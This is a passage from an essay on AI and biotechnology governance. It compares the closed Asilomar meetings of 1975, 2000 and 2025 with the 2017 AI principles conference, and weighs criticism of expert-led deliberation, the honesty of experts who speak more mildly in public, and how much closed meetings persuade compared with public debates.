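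About 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. They settled on containment, keeping new organisms inside the laboratory with physical and biological barriers. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded, according to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024). *Gene Therapy Called Too Risky* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) reported that high school students were by then performing the basic experiments that had once caused alarm.

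The main criticism is that the scientists set the terms of their own regulation. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, said in 1974 that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Alexander Capron, a legal scholar who attended, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the lawyers warned that less sympathetic outsiders would step in unless the scientists took the lead in being careful. Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' efforts commendable but inadequate. Stilgoe (2023) quotes his complaint that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

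According to *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Asilomar agenda also excluded ethics and biosecurity, and the scientists did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. Farmers, consumers and campaigners later fought for decades over genetically modified crops. *CRISPR Democracy* interprets that fight as the public reopening the questions that Asilomar had left out, but people might have fought over the crops even if the scientists had discussed those questions in 1975.

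Defenders of the meeting say it succeeded because of this same narrowness. In an opinion piece excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), Capron reported a consensus that the scientists had agreed only because the organizers deliberately limited the questions to safety. He also thought a group dominated by scientists was too self-interested to settle the wider questions gene editing now raises.

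Reporters attended the meeting Kennedy complained about, and *Rolling Stone* published a long account of it, which Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, calls magisterial. Reporters can tell the public what experts decided and how they argued, but they can't give the public a part in the decision. An organizer who publishes a recording therefore makes a meeting more transparent without addressing the charge that it is illegitimate.

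### What people concluded 25 years later

In February 2000 Capron's center at the University of Southern California held a three-day follow-up at Asilomar, also invitation-only, for more than 60 scientists and scholars. According to Blue and Hogan, the attendees agreed that the 1975 model was no longer appropriate. Opinions on biotechnology had become too polarized for consensus, scientists' assurances about containment had not calmed the public's worries about modified food, and commercial interests had given researchers conflicts of interest. The attendees wanted any future version to include people other than scientists and technology developers.

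The Los Angeles Times reported more disagreement. The scientists generally defended self-governance, while other scholars objected that it avoided open public discussion. Maxine Singer, who had helped organize the 1975 Asilomar meeting, argued that the public would have been more likely to accept genetically modified foods if agricultural scientists had held a similar meeting. Both accounts could be accurate, since a scientist can believe in self-governance and still think the conditions that made it work in 1975 no longer exist.

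Most of those present seemed to agree that the biggest change since 1975 was the growth of commercial biotechnology. Berg later warned that once corporate researchers dominated a field, it would be too late for scientists to find common cause with the public. By that standard, the 2017 conference on AI came late, because its guests included the heads of AI research at some of the world's largest technology companies.

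### The same criticism applied to AI

Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, who study how societies manage new technologies, responded to the AI principles in a 2017 *Guardian* article, "It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI". Six years later, Stilgoe wrote that the AI conference had been more inclusive than the biologists' meeting but had repeated some of its mistakes and produced "weak and speculative principles". He wanted to hear from people likely to use AI and from those whose livelihoods it might disrupt. He also complained that people in Silicon Valley who talk about democratizing AI tend to mean making it cheap and easy, not letting people decide.

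Blue and Hogan are harsher. They argue that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the conference to promote longtermism, which gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future, and so drew attention away from documented harms such as surveillance and racial bias. They also argue that FLI gave the public no chance to shape the agenda, and that the process strengthened the technology industry's control over AI governance.

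Some of their facts are wrong or doubtful. They write that more than 1,000 people attended, but other accounts suggest about 150. They may have confused guests with the researchers who signed the principles afterwards. They list Meredith Whittaker among the prominent critics who were absent, although she was there. They also describe the conference as focused on existential risk, but it had whole sessions on the economy and on law and ethics.

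These mistakes don't affect their complaint about who set the agenda, which applies at least as well to 150 guests as to 1,000. The charge of serving industry is harder to accept as it stands, because FLI asked AI companies in its 2023 letter to pause some of their work, and Yann LeCun, who worked for one of the biggest of those companies, argued against it. Blue and Hogan reply that FLI still assumed in the letter that laboratories and experts would write the safety rules.

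FLI has several answers to the charge of secrecy. It published many of the talks, the program and the participants' names, and it let anyone comment on the principles and sign them. That November it also invited Stilgoe and Maynard onto its podcast for the episode *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). Stilgoe told FLI's audience that the solution was to take control over the direction of technology away from "just the innovators". Maynard, who called himself something of a cynic about superintelligence, worried that focusing on speculative existential risks could make people miss smaller catastrophes that might come sooner.

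Few organizers give their critics that much time, and the podcast weakens any suggestion that FLI was hiding from criticism. But Stilgoe and Maynard spoke ten months after the guests voted on the wording. Anyone who disliked a principle could say so or refuse to sign.

Bill Hibbard, a researcher who has written on AI safety and ethics, was invited to the Puerto Rico meeting but not to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he objected that the principles called for transparency only about AI systems that cause harm or make judicial decisions. He wanted the public to know the purpose and workings of every advanced system, because otherwise people would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague principles fairly. He thought that he or either of two like-minded colleagues could have argued for this at Asilomar.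 They would still have needed the support of nine in ten guests, but in their absence the guests may never have considered the proposal.

How much this matters depends on how much authority organizers claim for the result. People are free to meet privately and publish what they think, and nobody had to obey the Asilomar principles. If the principles have done little to make AI more ethical, as Stilgoe believes, the guests hardly took a decision away from the public. But organizers can later cite such a text as evidence of broad agreement. In its 2023 letter, FLI cited the "widely-endorsed" principles to support a pause, although LeCun and probably other guests opposed one.

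Kennedy's complaint is also stronger when officials attend. Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the stricter confidentiality at The Curve partly to how seriously people in Washington now take AI. The Curve doesn't set policy, but if officials and company leaders began to settle policy in its private sessions, the Chatham House Rule would make it hard for outsiders to find out who had asked for what.

Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies the politics of technology, argues that the expert-led approach Asilomar reinforced has contributed to "a growing crisis of public trust" in science, according to Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025). She was speaking at a session on who takes part in discussions of AI. People plausibly resent decisions that affect them but that they can't influence. But it is hard to show how much distrust this approach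 has caused, because many other things affect trust in science and we can't observe what would have happened if the biologists at Asilomar had invited the public.

### The 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar

The organizers of the 50th anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried to address some of these criticisms. Cobb, a historian of genetic engineering who took part, writes that about 300 guests came from six continents, including journalists, campaigners for and against genetically modified crops, and members of Indigenous groups. A fifth of the guests were young researchers.

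They also published disagreements that a search for consensus might have hidden. The guests spent three months drafting and revising statements, which the organizers called "entreaties". In 2025, a statement could be published if at least 10% of attendees, or about 30 people, endorsed it, whereas at the AI conference in 2017 just over a tenth of attendees could block a principle. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) reports that 27 entreaties were published. The two on genetic engineering in conservation set out the arguments on each side without choosing between them.

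Skeptics of AI risk could benefit from the 2025 rule. If 30 of 300 guests thought talk of extinction was a distraction, they could publish a statement saying so beside the worried guests' statement. Readers would see both opinions, though a government looking for a single recommendation would get less help.

The wider guest list did not satisfy critics outside the meeting. According to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), 49 organizations, including GMWatch, and 41 individuals signed a statement rejecting the meeting as "a closed-door event of screened participants". GMWatch also reported that several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend but did not get in.

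Stevens and Newman, who belong to a group that signed the statement, also objected to the press rules. Journalists had to register and identify themselves, the organizers encouraged them not to publish until the meeting ended, and participants could declare a working discussion off the record. The sponsors included the drug company Amgen. The organizers said that the funders had no direct influence on the meeting's design or aims, but outsiders had little way to verify this.

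Stevens and Newman had noticed before the meeting that human genetic engineering was not on the agenda, and Cobb confirms that the guests didn't discuss it. He also heard no real discussion of "gain of function" research, in which virologists study how dangerous natural viruses might become, even though the organizers had raised the subject. So an important question can go undiscussed without anyone suppressing it. A critic who did attend complained in a report for GMWatch that nobody asked why the public had lost trust in biotechnology.

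### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders have reason to doubt what they hear about a private meeting, even if the organizers had the right to hold it. They usually can't tell which participants changed their minds, which arguments persuaded them, or whether those participants were partly trying to please a funder. FLI named its sponsors, but outsiders couldn't see how having two of them there, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, affected conversations at dinner.

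Reports of success are also likely to be selective. In a hypothetical example, 20 skeptics attend a closed meeting. Three leave more worried about AI risk, three leave less worried and 14 don't change their minds. The hosts, who are worried themselves, ask the first three for permission to quote them. Outsiders then hear only about the three who moved toward the hosts' view, although the group's average view didn't change. This can happen even if the hosts are honest, because they may be more likely to notice good news. Skeptics who hosted a meeting would have the same problem.

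The 1975 meeting is a real example of hidden interests. A few weeks before it began, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique of genetic engineering. Cobb thinks that if this had come out at the time, people would have seen the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves as a way to get rich. Berg's reaction suggests that the patent didn't motivate him. But the public had good reason to want to know about it, and it didn't come out even though journalists attended the meeting.

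A full transcript might not have revealed it either. A list of everyone's financial interests would have been more useful, and organizers can publish one without disclosing what anyone said. They can also publish the totals from an anonymous survey taken before and after the meeting, including how many people moved in the unwanted direction. Guests could still voice tentative ideas with both measures in place.

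Even complete openness can't reveal everything. According to Cobb, members of the friendly Soviet delegation in 1975 were involved in a secret biological weapons program that had recently begun. Nobody would have learned this from a recording of the sessions.

Another benefit of openness is that people can be held to promises they make in public. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the biologists of 1975 as taking responsibility by talking about it in front of witnesses. At a closed meeting, the only witnesses are the other guests, who may have agreed not to say who promised what.

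### Stronger fears in private than in public

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, who are themselves worried about AI risk, made a related accusation in their 2023 essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They wrote that some people who work on AI risk voice much stronger fears in private than in public, and they rejected strategy as an excuse for this.

Such a gap did exist for the privately worried colleagues Stuart Russell described in 2015, and for some industry leaders before they signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But keeping quiet is not the same as lying. Suppose a researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe tells a reporter that the risk deserves more research. She has left out how worried she is, but she hasn't lied, as she would have if she had said she wasn't worried.

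People can defend the first answer as tact. An advocate who would like AI development to stop may ask a legislator for safety tests because the legislator might require those. A scientist may keep to claims she can support with evidence and share her guesses only with friends. The mild open letter of 2015 is an example of tact that misled nobody. Eliezer Yudkowsky and LeCun both signed it, and anyone who wondered whether Yudkowsky feared something worse than "potential pitfalls" could read his published work.

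Tact is more of a problem when the experts' stronger opinions aren't available elsewhere. If ten experts each recommend modest tests, a legislator can't tell whether they think tests are enough or are asking for what they expect to get. Tact may also lead the experts to misread one another, prolonging pluralistic ignorance.

When experts speak more mildly in public than in private, closed meetings can make the problem better or worse. The experts may discover in private that they agree and then say so together, as many did in 2023. But if they go on speaking mildly in public, a guest who promised to follow the Chatham House Rule can't name anyone whose public statements contradict what they said in the room. Defenders of the rule can fairly answer that the guest might never have heard the stronger opinion without it.

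Leahy and Alfour's standard of honesty would also apply to people on the other side. A skeptic who humors worried hosts over dinner and then mocks them online is giving two audiences different messages, and so is an AI company's employee who privately doubts the grand claims made for its products. It is hard to judge how common this is on either side, because most of the evidence consists of private conversations.

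### Eighty guests or a hundred thousand viewers

The Puerto Rico conference had about 80 guests, while an online debate can draw more than a million views. A closed meeting can make up for its small size only if its guests change their minds more than viewers do, or if they influence many other people. A simple product makes the comparison clearer:

effect = people reached × average shift × influence on others

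The average shift is the average change in people's estimates of the risk, in percentage points. A person with an influence of 1 counts as much as an ordinary viewer, and one with an influence of 10 has ten times the total effect when she changes her mind. All the numbers below are invented. The debate reaches 100,000 people and shifts their estimates by 0.1 points on average, and the meeting shifts its guests' estimates by 2 points.

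| Setting | People | Average shift | Influence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Meeting, guests with modest influence | 80 | 2 | 10 | 1,600 |
| Meeting, break-even | 80 | 2 | 62.5 | 10,000 |
| Meeting, guests with great influence | 80 | 2 | 500 | 80,000 |

The debate has about six times the meeting's effect in the first comparison and an eighth of the meeting's effect in the last. The only difference is the assumed influence, which nobody has measured. A professor may affect a few dozen students and colleagues, while millions of people may hear that a Turing Award winner has changed their mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, participants on both sides expected to revise their own estimates if certain respected people revised theirs, but this was only a prediction about their own behavior.

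The average can also hide how much the effect depends on one guest. Suppose 79 of the guests have an influence of 10 and one famous guest has an influence of 5,000. If everyone moves by 2 points, the effect is (79 × 10 + 5,000) × 2 = 11,580, slightly more than the debate's. If everyone except the famous guest moves, the effect is only 1,580. This is a serious weakness in the case for small meetings of eminent people, because the best-known skeptics at Asilomar, LeCun and Andrew Ng, did not adopt their hosts' view. A famous guest who does change her mind but tells nobody outside the meeting also has much less influence than her fame suggests.

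The debate's numbers are just as uncertain. The audience for Nate Soares's talk at Harvard raised its estimates by about 6 points on average, 60 times the shift assumed here. But its members had chosen to attend, and they heard no opposing speaker. With skilled opponents on stage, the average shift could be zero or negative. A YouTube view may also last only a few seconds.

The product measures how much people are persuaded, not whether they should be. A meeting that makes influential skeptics more worried can have a large effect and still spread an error if the worried researchers are wrong. The same is true of a debate that wrongly reassures a million people. Organizers can also use both settings. FLI put the superintelligence panel online after Asilomar, so people who weren't invited could at least hear that part of the argument.

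### People missing from both settings

The people most often absent are those harmed by existing AI systems and many of the researchers who study those harms. Blue and Hogan's list of absent critics includes Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, as well as Whittaker. In 2023, Gebru, Bender and two other researchers publicly attacked FLI's pause letter, arguing that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what AI can do and shift responsibility away from the companies that build it. If they had attended a closed meeting, they might have raised the same objections there, and researchers worried about AI risk would have had to answer them before publishing the letter.

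Such critics may also have good reasons to decline. A researcher who thinks that extinction is a distraction could make the subject look more respectable by spending a weekend discussing it. The organizers could offer her a session on present harms, as FLI did with jobs and law, but that may not be enough if the event is still mainly about superintelligence.

Public debates often leave out the same people as closed meetings, because organizers choose the speakers and the question. At the Munk Debate, the audience could vote only on a motion about existential threat, so Melanie Mitchell had to talk about present harms mainly as a reason to vote against it.
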